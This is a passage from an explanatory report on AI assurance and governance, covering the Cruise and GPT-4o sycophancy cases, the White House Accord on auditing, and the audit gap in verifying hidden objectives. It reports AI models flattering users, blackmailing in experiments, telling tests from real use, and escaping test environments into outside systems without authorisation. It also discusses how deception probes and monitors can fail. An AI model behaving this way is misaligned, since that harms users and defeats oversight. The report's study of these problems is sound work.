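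California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the US Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced that Cruise had also accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

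Quinn Emanuel, whose clients were Cruise and GM, concluded in January 2024 that the evidence it had reviewed did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, observes that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's. The report is still very critical of Cruise's leaders. But both commissioned reports exclude Cruise's wider safety processes, so they do not amount to a full safety investigation.

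The failures needed separate remedies. The car needed better collision detection to avoid dragging the pedestrian, and the company needed to report the accident honestly. When Surve and colleagues apply their method to the accident, they also find failures in perception, decision-making, human oversight and governance. This shows that the distinctions help people analyse an accident afterwards, but it is much weaker evidence that confusing the terms caused this one. A bad design assumption, poor communication and fear of hostile headlines explain most of what happened, and they would have been just as harmful at a company that used the terms correctly.

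### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after the release was complete. The sycophantic new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

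OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that results looked good in the company's evaluations of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide. None of the tests required before launch tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.

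OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials measure, among other things, how often users give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The update had added the same kind of feedback to the model's training, which probably made the model more agreeable. So the trial may well have given better scores for the behaviour that OpenAI needed to catch, since users might give a thumbs-up to an answer that encourages them in a rash decision.

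Before each launch, expert testers also talk to the model. Some said this version "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Their unease looks like a clear warning in hindsight, but it would have been harder to interpret at the time.

OpenAI had to choose between the test results and the testers' doubts. It writes, "We decided to launch the model," but doesn't name the person or committee that decided. It calls the decision "the wrong call".

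This is only partly a case of treating a passed test as permission to release. By OpenAI's account, the company considered holding the update back but gave too little weight to evidence that was hard to measure. The company's rules made that mistake easier, because problems with a model's general behaviour did not formally count as reasons to block a launch. OpenAI published the account itself, four days after the withdrawal began, so it is limited evidence of how people inside the company reasoned.

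OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. The evaluations should help to catch sycophancy, but the new rule on blocking launches matters more for faults that nobody has thought to measure.

### Who should own what

Many large organisations divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes. The first line is operations staff, who do the work and own its risks. The second is risk oversight specialists, who set methods and challenge what operations staff report. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the first two are doing their jobs and reports to the governing body instead of to managers.

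The hospital's pharmacy and wards would run the checking procedure. A clinical risk team would choose the planted errors and count the misses, so that the chief pharmacist would not be assessing the pharmacy's own work. Internal auditors would check whether the risk team's counts were honest and whether anyone acted on them. The board would still decide the limit and who may suspend the assistant. The outside testing firm would not belong to any of the three lines, because even the internal auditors are hospital employees.

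Responsibility is often less clear in practice. In Schellman's survey, 42% of respondents said that the chief information officer or head of IT was mainly responsible for decisions to buy AI, according to IT Brief Australia. That is reasonable for choosing a product, but if a hospital's board has not decided how many wrong doses to tolerate, the same person may end up deciding. Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit* reports that 48% of boards in Grant Thornton's survey had set no expectations for AI governance, while three-quarters had approved major AI investments.

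A small firm can use the three lines model without creating a department for each line, because the model describes roles. The firm can combine some of them as long as nobody is the only judge of their own work. A supplier with 12 employees has no risk department and will never hire an internal auditor, but one engineer could build the assistant, a clinician on the staff could decide whether its test results were good enough, and a director who did neither could approve the release. An outsider could spend a few days each year checking the records.

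This arrangement would still be weaker than a separate audit team. All 12 people may own shares and want the sale, so the firm should call the result an internal review, not independent assurance. The firm's small size doesn't limit the possible harm, since 12 people could supply an assistant to 50 hospitals. Desai argues that expectations should match the risks and that very expensive assurance would exclude smaller developers. If a small supplier's product is risky, the hospitals could share the cost of one testing firm.

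An organisation can have many staff responding to an accident and still have no one in charge. More than 200 Cruise employees passed through the online "war room" after the accident, and Quinn Emanuel concluded that there was "no captain of the ship".

### What a buyer learns from each document

A supplier may offer a hospital a SOC 2 report, one of the most common kinds of evidence in the technology industry. For this report, an accountant examines a service company's controls against criteria from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. A Type II report is better evidence than a policy because it covers both the design of the controls and how well they worked over a set period, as Trend Hunter's *DuploCloud Completes Its SOC 2 Type II Examination* describes. However, KPMG expects forthcoming changes to the criteria to cover newer technologies such as AI, so current reports may cover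 AI very little.

AIUC-1 concerns the product more directly. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025) describes it as verifying a specific AI system or product through quarterly red teaming (tests in which people try to make the system misbehave) and annual reviews of its controls. Desai reports that the AICPA and AIUC now offer a SOC 2 examination and AIUC-1 certification together.

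The hospital could compare the documents like this:

| Document | What it covers | What the hospital learns | What it still has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The supplier's management system, within a stated scope | The supplier's way of managing AI met the standard, judging from a sample | Does the scope include the assistant, and how often is the assistant wrong? |
| SOC 2 Type II report | The supplier's controls over a stated period | Whether controls on matters such as security worked | Do any of these controls affect the accuracy of the drafts? |
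| AIUC-1 certificate | One AI system or product | The product met the standard after hostile tests and a review of its controls | Did the tests include wrong doses and missing drugs? |
| Evaluation report | One version of a model or system, on a particular set of cases | How it performed on those cases | Do the cases resemble this hospital's patients? |
| Safety case | A claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use | Why the supplier believes the claim, and which doubts remain | Who has tried to prove it wrong, and does the hospital's use match? |

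The hospital should also ask how involved the assessor was in the work it assessed. According to Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's team first helps a company fix the gaps in its controls and then runs the technical tests, before the certification audit. A certifier working to ISO/IEC 42001 is not allowed to advise its clients in this way. Desai calls the joint offering with AIUC promising, but writes that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the same firm helped design the controls under review. That warning seems to apply to AIUC-1. AIUC's help may well make a product safer, but the hospital would still have reason to want test results from someone who had not helped the company.

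A supplier could hand over all five documents without any of them covering drug omissions, the errors that clinicians find hardest to notice. The hospital would then have to test for omissions itself or pay someone else to do it.

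## Laws and agreements that ask for proof of safety

A hospital can ask the supplier of its assistant for evidence about missing drugs, and can switch suppliers if it refuses. The hospital has much less influence over the company that developed the language model inside the assistant. Governments have more influence, and many now ask the developers of the most capable models for evidence of safety. The value of that evidence depends on what officials ask for and whether anyone outside the company can check the answer.

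### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a two-page voluntary commitment called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft, a reported signatory of the Dumfries House Principles, is not among them.

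"Superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities, but in the Accord it means AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). On the same day, Trump signed an executive order under which federal agencies are to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Duball also calls the Accord the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

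The companies agreed that anyone who trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control and audit. They belong to different parts of the loop between a board, its managers and its assurers:

| Layer | Its job | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop models hacking into systems | Management, including measures that serve safety |
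| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems found | Internal assurance, with some management |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | Third-party assurance, if the assessor really is independent |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three and make sure the company fixes problems | Governance |

This is a sensible structure, close to the three lines model with an outside assessor added. The board committee hears directly from the auditors, so it can learn of an unwelcome finding even if executives leave it out of their summary. A company could strengthen the arrangement by letting the committee choose the external auditor.

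Safety is the objective of all four layers but gets less attention. The clearest safety requirement is that models should not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino links this requirement to recent incidents, including four in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Görgen (2026) recounts in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that OpenAI had also confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

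For biological and chemical risks, the Accord asks companies to monitor what their models can do and to fix the issues they identify. Each company has to decide for itself how dangerous an ability must be before it counts as an issue, so it is hard to check whether a company has complied.

Under the Accord, external auditors assess whether a company's controls are working. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies are to hire these auditors by 31 December 2026, but its title describes a broader task than the Accord gives them. At the hospital, such an auditor could find every control working even if 20 patients a year went home with a seriously wrong list.

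### What the Accord leaves open

An auditor needs criteria, and the signatories have not yet agreed on them. They promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Stan reports that they have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, so companies will hire their auditors before the standards exist. That is harmless if the auditors spend the first weeks getting to know the company. If they issue conclusions before then, they will have to use their own criteria or the company's. Under ISAE 3000, an accountant could not accept an engagement on that basis.

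The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also covers different kinds of work. One company could hire a team of hackers to spend three weeks trying to make its model break out of a test environment. Another could hire an accounting firm to read the logs of its monitoring system and interview the staff. Each would learn something the other missed, and both could say they had kept the commitment.

The Accord does not define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest, which Desai calls a critical gap. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and outside review of assessors' work. Technical evaluators understand how models behave, and assurance professionals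 understand controls and evidence, but Desai argues that neither group is automatically qualified to assess a whole system. Stricter rules would probably bring business to Desai's own firm, but the Accord does leave these points undefined.

The Accord also sets no consequences for a company that ignores its auditor. Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Görgen objects that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) also criticizes the Accord for leaving companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

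Suppose an auditor finds that a company's monitors miss half of its models' attempts to reach the internet. The board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the monitors. If the committee decides the fix can wait until after a launch, the Accord gives nobody outside the company a way to overrule it. An honest assessor could resign, and customers might eventually ask why the assessor left.

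### The case for a short voluntary text

The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg defending the Accord as "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". Companies that compete with each other and disagree about how dangerous AI is would have struggled to agree on error rates or access rights. They did agree that someone independent should check their controls and report to the board, and adding detail to an accepted structure is easier than negotiating the structure and the detail together.

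In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) also sees the commitment as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. Londono considers it a positive step in many ways but acknowledges that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

The Accord also has the advantage of speed. If the companies keep to their dates, they will have hired auditors about three months after signing, whereas the EU had to postpone its detailed rules for high-risk AI. A short text can also remain useful after a change in technology that would make a detailed one obsolete. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, so the Accord need not be a permanent substitute for regulation.

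The US government seems in no hurry to take that step. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

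The defence convincingly explains why the text is short, but it is a weaker reason for outsiders to trust the results, because a company can sign whether its controls are good or poor. The standards due in January should show whether the companies will accept criteria that some of them would fail.

### The audit gap

A more basic problem is that assessors may lack the evidence they need, even with better criteria and stricter independence. In the hospital's log, for example, a careful check looks almost the same as a careless one. If a law required proof that clinicians were paying attention but gave inspectors only the log, even an excellent inspector could not provide that proof.

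In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that many AI rules require evidence that independent assessors lack the access to obtain. They call this shortfall in access the audit gap, a name adapted from an accountancy term for the difference between what auditors can verify and what readers of accounts expect of them.

They measure access on a scale with five levels:

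1. **Behavioural:** assessors see what goes into a model and what comes out.
2. **Outside-the-box:** they also see documents about how the developer built and tested it.
3. **Grey-box:** they see some of the model's internals.
4. **White-box:** they can examine the model's internals fully.
5. **State-embedded:** the highest level on the scale.

For each rule, *A* is the level of access that its accepted evidence requires, and *V* is the level that independent assessors routinely get. If *V* is at least as high as *A*, assessors can check the claim and the rule is green. If *V* is lower, the rule is amber when secure access-sharing arrangements could close the gap, and red when closing it would require access that nobody yet provides at scale.

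Seth and Sankarapu set *V* by looking at what the UK's AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI received from AI companies under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, excluding one-off arrangements. The levels are ranks, not quantities, so nobody can say that one gap is twice as wide as another.

Seth and Sankarapu rated 21 instruments, including laws, guidelines and recommendations. Seventeen came from 13 jurisdictions and appeared after 2019. The other four are for comparison, and include a vetoed Californian bill and the AI companies' voluntary frameworks. Seth and Sankarapu discuss seven instruments in detail, and none of these is rated green for all of its claims.

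### The ratings for Europe, California and Singapore

| Instrument | Access that its evidence is said to assume | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 of the EU AI Act | Behaviour and documents | Amber |
| California's SB 53 | Behaviour and documents | Red |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Behaviour | Green for some claims, amber for others |

Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, which are risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. These developers must evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A regulator can read a developer's test reports and could arrange for an outsider to repeat the tests. Finding out whether the model would behave differently outside a test might require access to its internals. Seth and Sankarapu's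 amber rating means they think secure arrangements could in principle provide enough access.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Seth and Sankarapu rate it red because they think claims about a model's catastrophic capabilities depend on access to its internals that assessors do not routinely get.

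They compare SB 53 with SB 1047, a stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required third-party safety assessments and the ability to shut a model down, with civil penalties for violations. In their view, SB 53 kept the earlier bill's claims about catastrophic risk but replaced the means of verifying them with disclosure and a short deadline for reporting incidents.

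The contrast is real but slightly overstated. SB 53 still has civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer must also disclose how far it involved third-party evaluators, but it can comply by disclosing that it hardly used them. The public may therefore learn that a claim is unchecked without anyone having to check it.

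The law's effect will depend largely on how officials apply it. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

Singapore's AI Verify gets the best rating. This voluntary testing framework links each of its principles, such as fairness, to technical tests and a questionnaire about the developer's processes. The hospital's supplier could use this approach to compare the assistant's error rates for different ethnic groups. An independent tester with enough suitable cases could repeat the comparison without seeing inside the model, so claims like this are rated green. The other half of the rating is amber because the framework's tests cannot settle whether a model has hidden objectives or deceives people.

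### Why tests can show an ability but not the absence of a hidden aim

A single test can prove that a model has an ability, even if the model fails later tests. For example, a model that breaks into a computer on a test network can break into that kind of computer. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the testers may have given poor instructions or the model may have held back.

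Showing that a model has no hidden objective is harder still. The model inside the discharge assistant could favour one company's drugs, but only when it detects that a real patient will receive them. In every test, its drafts would be as good as an honest model's and its records would be identical, so nobody could use the records to tell the two models apart.

Each extra clean draft helped the hospital to rule out a rare error, but extra tests may contribute nothing here. To see why, let *h* be the chance, before testing, that a model has a hidden objective, and let *c* be the chance that such a model would get through every test without revealing it. Assume that a model with no hidden objective always passes. After a clean set of tests, the chance that the model has a hidden objective is

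*hc* / (*hc* + 1 − *h*)

Suppose *h* is one in 100. If the model hides its objective perfectly, *c* is 1 and the answer stays at one in 100, however many tests the developer runs. If the model instead reveals its objective once in every 10,000 tests on average, the chance that it gets through 30,000 independent tests without doing so is about 0.05, and the answer falls to roughly one in 2,000.

So behavioural tests are quite informative against careless concealment but useless against perfect concealment, and nobody knows which kind a particular model would be capable of. A developer who reports the figure of one in 2,000 has assumed a rate of slips that the tests cannot measure.

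Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments by Aengus Lynch and colleagues in which models from several leading developers resorted to behaviour such as blackmail when their goals conflicted with their instructions or circumstances. The models also distinguished tests from real use. Models that can do this could behave well only when they think they are being tested, although the experiments do not show that models behave this selectively in ordinary deployment.

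Looking inside a model can help. In one experiment that Seth and Sankarapu describe, teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objective, and those with tools for examining its internals did much better than a team without access to the relevant data. In another, researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell strategically deceptive answers from honest ones. The probes detected 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

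Even with those impressive figures, the value of an alarm depends on how rare deception is. Suppose a model gives a million answers and 100 are deceptive. The probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so roughly one alarm in 100 would be real. That might be good enough to decide which answers people should investigate, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a model of deception.

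Both experiments also needed access that current laws do not give assessors. A probe trained on known kinds of deception may miss an unfamiliar kind too. Seth and Sankarapu accept that methods for examining models' internals are not yet mature enough to close the gap on their own.

### How far the argument holds

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their ratings depend partly on judgement. Identifying what evidence a rule accepts is mostly description, but deciding what access an assessor should be able to get involves a value judgement. They report that their overall finding still held when they changed the disputed ratings. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original text, including Article 55, SB 53 and AI Verify, and used secondary sources for the rest.

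Some ratings are hard to derive from the published method. The table of main cases lists the same assumed access for Article 55 and SB 53, but one is rated amber and the other red. For the OECD's recommendation on AI, the table lists only behavioural access, which assessors routinely have, so the formula should give a green rating, but Seth and Sankarapu rate it amber. They appear to have considered not only the evidence that a rule accepts but also what an assessor would need to verify its most ambitious claims. That is reasonable to study, but it makes the gap look like a property of the rules when it partly reflects how ambitiously someone reads them.

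Several of these rules require a documented process rather than proof. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate models and to assess and reduce risks, but not to prove that a model has no hidden objective. A developer can likewise satisfy much of SB 53 by publishing its methods and following them. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish what is enough to comply with a law from what an outsider can verify, so their red rating for SB 53 is not a criticism of its drafting and does not mean that companies are breaking it.

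The gap causes harm when somebody treats compliance as proof of safety. A minister might say that a model "meets Europe's safety rules" and leave the public believing that officials have ruled out a hidden objective. This can happen even if the developer has done everything the law requires and officials have reviewed its documents competently. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile assurance" if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it or if it goes further than its evidence can support, though such a claim may still be true.

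A regulator could also avoid the problem by asking whether the developer's controls would contain the model if it had bad aims, rather than whether it has them. The hospital similarly relies on clinicians to catch errors it cannot prevent. Seth and Sankarapu reply that controls limit risk only while they hold, and that some rules require evidence about the model itself. The reply is fair, but lawmakers can change what their rules require. The Accord is better designed on this point than its critics allow, because its external auditors have to judge whether controls work, and tests can provide good evidence about that.

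The ratings may also be going out of date. Seth and Sankarapu based *V* on access agreements from 2024 and 2025, before OpenAI's embedded assessments. One programme at one company does not make such access routine, but this sort of change could turn a red rating amber.

Seth and Sankarapu name three findings that would make them substantially revise their position over the next two or three years. The first is that evaluators can catch hidden objectives before release without looking inside models. The second is that evidence from inside models is no better than well-designed behavioural tests. The third is that oversight bodies accept evidence about a developer's processes as sufficient to show that a catastrophic risk is absent. This third finding would be a weak test, because officials can accept evidence that does not support the claim, which is the mistake Seth and Sankarapu warn about.

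### Closing the gap

As one remedy, Seth and Sankarapu want lawmakers to state what tests and documents can and cannot establish, and to set separate standards for measurable properties, such as error rates, and for the absence of hidden ones. This would place almost no burden on developers, and would stop regulators from accepting a clean test record as proof that a system has no hidden properties.

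They also propose a voluntary pilot in which assessors would get deeper access. A developer would make a specific claim, for example that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. Alongside ordinary test results, it would supply three kinds of internal evidence:

- **A linear probe** that detects from the model's internal activity whether a request is of the forbidden kind.
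- **Activation patching**, in which researchers alter parts of that activity to find out which parts the refusals depend on.
- **A comparison of the model before and after safety training**, to show that the training produced the relevant feature.

An independent verifier would repeat the work in a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment where it could run tests but not copy the model. The verifier or another independent body would set minimum scores beforehand, which the developer could agree to raise but not lower. The verifier would also have a fixed computing budget, perhaps one day on a single advanced chip, so that it could not keep searching until it found something. It would publish the result even if the tests did not support the evidence.

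The pilot is currently practical only for fairly small models. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and some patching are possible on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but that full patching on models with 405 billion or more remains a goal. The pilot may therefore not yet be practical for the most capable models, which are the main concern of Article 55 and SB 53.

A developer could also train a model to produce the internal patterns that a probe detects, without those patterns controlling what the model does. Seth and Sankarapu require three kinds of evidence partly because faking all three should be harder. They think the strongest objection to their proposal is that it might replace one fragile kind of assurance with another, and they say regulators should narrow their demands if the pilot fails.

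The pilot is also limited to claims that a verifier can check on a set of test cases, such as the claim that a model refuses to help with weapons. It could show why the model refuses, which would be a real advance on counting refusals. But it could not establish whether the model has a hidden objective, which is the hardest part of the problem the pilot is meant to address.

The pilot does include some of what the Accord lacks. The two can be set beside Desai's recommendations:

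| Proposal | Who sets the criteria | Who may assess | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The companies, which will meet to agree on standards | An independent auditor or evaluator, with no stated qualifications | A board committee should make sure the company fixes the problem |
| Desai | Not specified, though assessors must use defined criteria | People with minimum qualifications who disclose their conflicts of interest | The developer decides on further tests, repairs or limits on release |
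| Seth and Sankarapu's pilot | The verifier or another independent body sets the minimum | An independent verifier | The verifier publishes it |

Under all three, the developer still decides whether to release the model. Publication would put pressure on a company that wanted to ignore a bad result, but only a law could give a public authority the power to block the release.

### Britain's plan to build a profession

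The UK government has concentrated on the people who assess AI systems. Its roadmap for third-party AI assurance, published in September 2025, estimated that the British market had 524 firms and was worth £1.01 billion. The government was less sure about the quality of their services. A hospital choosing between these firms might be unable to tell which ones understand language models and which only claim to.

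The roadmap considered three ways to deal with this. The government could support a profession, so that individual assessors had recognised skills and standards of conduct, encourage certification of the processes that assessors use, or encourage accreditation of the firms that employ them. The roadmap put the profession first and described the other two as premature. It did not cover certification of AI products, such as a national safety mark for the discharge assistant.

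This order makes sense while the methods are changing quickly. Certifying a process requires agreement on what a good process is, and an accreditor needs a settled standard to compare firms against. If the government had fixed a testing method in 2025, firms might still be using it on models that can recognise the tests. A well-trained person can switch to a better method and can refuse to sign a conclusion that the evidence does not support.

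With a profession, as with the other options, clients may also trust an assessor's title more than the available methods justify, especially for claims about hidden objectives, where even the best assessor has little evidence. A good code of conduct would therefore have to require assessors to state what they could not establish.

The roadmap's plan depended on a consortium for much of this work, and that consortium launched in June 2026. It can help define what a competent assessor knows and how one should behave, but assessors still need access to an AI company's models, which takes either the company's consent or a law requiring the company to grant it.

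## How policy debates mix the terms

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute, which tests AI companies' models with their consent, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June 2025, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A government can change such an institute's objective, legal powers or testing programme, or it can change only the name. People can argue for a long time about whether a country has "abandoned AI safety" if nobody says which of these changes they mean.

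### Two institutes change their names

Britain's AI Safety Institute was originally tasked with evaluating risks from the most advanced models. Zhao recounts that when the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, ministers put national security and criminal misuse at the centre of its mission. But the institute had already defined safety and security separately under its old name, in terms that Qi and colleagues found compatible with their own.

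The institute had no powers before it was renamed, and it gained none. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it cannot compel a company to share a model. Its testing continued, and over three years it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Peter Kyle, the minister who announced the new name, had said the institute's work would not change.

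A critic who says Britain has moved away from AI safety and an official who says the work is the same could both be right, because the critic is talking about the institute's objective and the official about its tests. To really disagree, they would need to find something the institute used to test and no longer does.

In the United States, people were arguing about the institute's scope well before it was renamed. Qi and colleagues describe a panel convened by the National AI Advisory Committee, where some speakers worried that definitions of AI safety were becoming too broad. Others replied that the institute could not meet its safety objectives without a broad scope.

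In June 2025, the Commerce Department announced that the renamed centre would focus on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and serve as the AI industry's main contact in government for testing. Companies would still take part voluntarily. The US institute's objective therefore changed more than the UK institute's, and neither gained the power to require companies to hand over a model.

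Seth and Sankarapu see a wider trend in the titles of the international AI summits, which went from "Safety" at Bletchley in 2023 to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi. They accept that each change had its own cause, but argue that governments no longer present testing models for catastrophic risks before release as their main concern. That may be true of how governments talk, but the summit titles are weaker evidence of what they do, because in September 2026 two governments were competing to test new models first.

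### Should Britain's institute have a new role?

That month, the White House asked the leading AI companies to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer count on early access and should find other ways to be useful.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest, among other things, supporting Britain's assurance industry. Several other national institutes already use Inspect, the institute's free testing software, and it could become the standard tool for assurance firms too. The institute could also help write the requirements for firms that test AI for critical national infrastructure, and the accreditation service UKAS could then "certify" the firms that met them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that this would go beyond the institute's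 present remit and would need a political decision.

The suggestion is sensible, but it would not solve the governance problem that prompted it. The institute lost access because nobody in Britain had the authority to require it. Better tools and more firms would strengthen assurance, but a British firm would still need the company's permission to test an unreleased model. Only legislation could change that, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recognise, and even a British law might not help much if a company released its model elsewhere first.

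The suggestion itself also has problems. UKAS would be accrediting assurance firms, which the government's own roadmap had called premature. If every firm used Inspect, they might all miss the same faults. An institute that helped firms win contracts would also be badly placed to criticise their work.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

The British renaming is hard to express in Chinese, because *anquan* is the usual translation of both "safety" and "security". Zhao, of Wuhan University, uses the renaming to introduce a proposal, published in May 2026, that engineers and scholars keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* for security. *Anbao* already has this protective sense in public life. China's embassy in Peru, for example, uses it in the name of a scheme to protect Chinese staff and businesses with help from the Peruvian police.

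Zhao would keep the names of laws and existing standards. Writers would cite official titles as they are and add the more precise term in a note, a practice Zhao calls "dual-track". New papers, textbooks and project documents would adopt *anbao* first. People would then spread the term or drop it, depending on whether it proved useful.

Having two words would benefit standards mainly through the paperwork that engineers build around them. At present, "safety case" and "security case" can have the same Chinese translation. A reviewer who receives an "*anquan* case" might check it thoroughly for accidents and never ask about attackers. With two words, a checklist would have a line for each. Zhao argues that the ambiguity is most harmful in checklists, templates and databases, where there is no conversation to supply the missing context. This is plausible, although Zhao supports it with examples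 and does not count how often the ambiguity has led to mistakes.

The new terms would not settle every case either. Zhao's definition of safety covers harm from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and the definition of security covers protection against misuse. Two engineers could adopt both definitions and still disagree about whether a fraudster using a chatbot to write convincing letters is a safety problem or a security problem.

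Zhao wrote the proposal for engineers, but diplomats could use it too. Suppose China and the United States agreed to tell each other about serious AI *anquan* incidents, and the English text used the word "safety". If a thief then copied the weights of an American model without hurting anyone, the Americans might not consider it a safety incident they had to report, while Chinese officials could reasonably expect to be told.

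If the draft had used both *anquan* and *anbao*, the two sides would have had to discuss thefts before they signed, and might have found that neither was willing to report them. The clearer draft might then have committed them to less, but both sides would have understood their commitments. Qi and colleagues note that nuclear treaties already treat safety and security separately.

"AI assurance" is harder to translate because Chinese has no settled term for it. Zhao knows of no accepted equivalent in China's national standard on AI terminology, and provisionally uses *AI baozhang*, adding the English where necessary. Keeping the English is useful because *baozhang* can also mean a guarantee. A buyer might take an "AI *baozhang* report" as a promise that the system is safe, even if the assurer had concluded that it was not.

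### Is Anthropic "a safe AI company"?

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic launched its share offering, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its best-known line is "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to the organisers' newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

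*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the center's three charges against Anthropic. The first is that the company warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, but presents it to investors as one of its main advantages. The second is that in February it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. The third is that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

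Engineers call a system safe for a stated use, so the meaning of "a safe company" is not obvious. It could mean that Anthropic's models are unlikely to do unacceptable harm, that its leaders make responsible decisions, or that outsiders have good reason to believe what it says about its models. The three charges are almost entirely about its leaders' decisions, so they are claims about governance. A reader who sees only the headline could easily think that somebody tested Claude and found it dangerous.

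METR's reviews of Anthropic are mostly about evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. The safety claim was therefore probably true, but the assurance for it was poor, because Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and insufficiently detailed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

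Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which followed in August, led to a dispute about how much AI had sped up the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was a speedup factor just below two, but it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

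The number matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold at two. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

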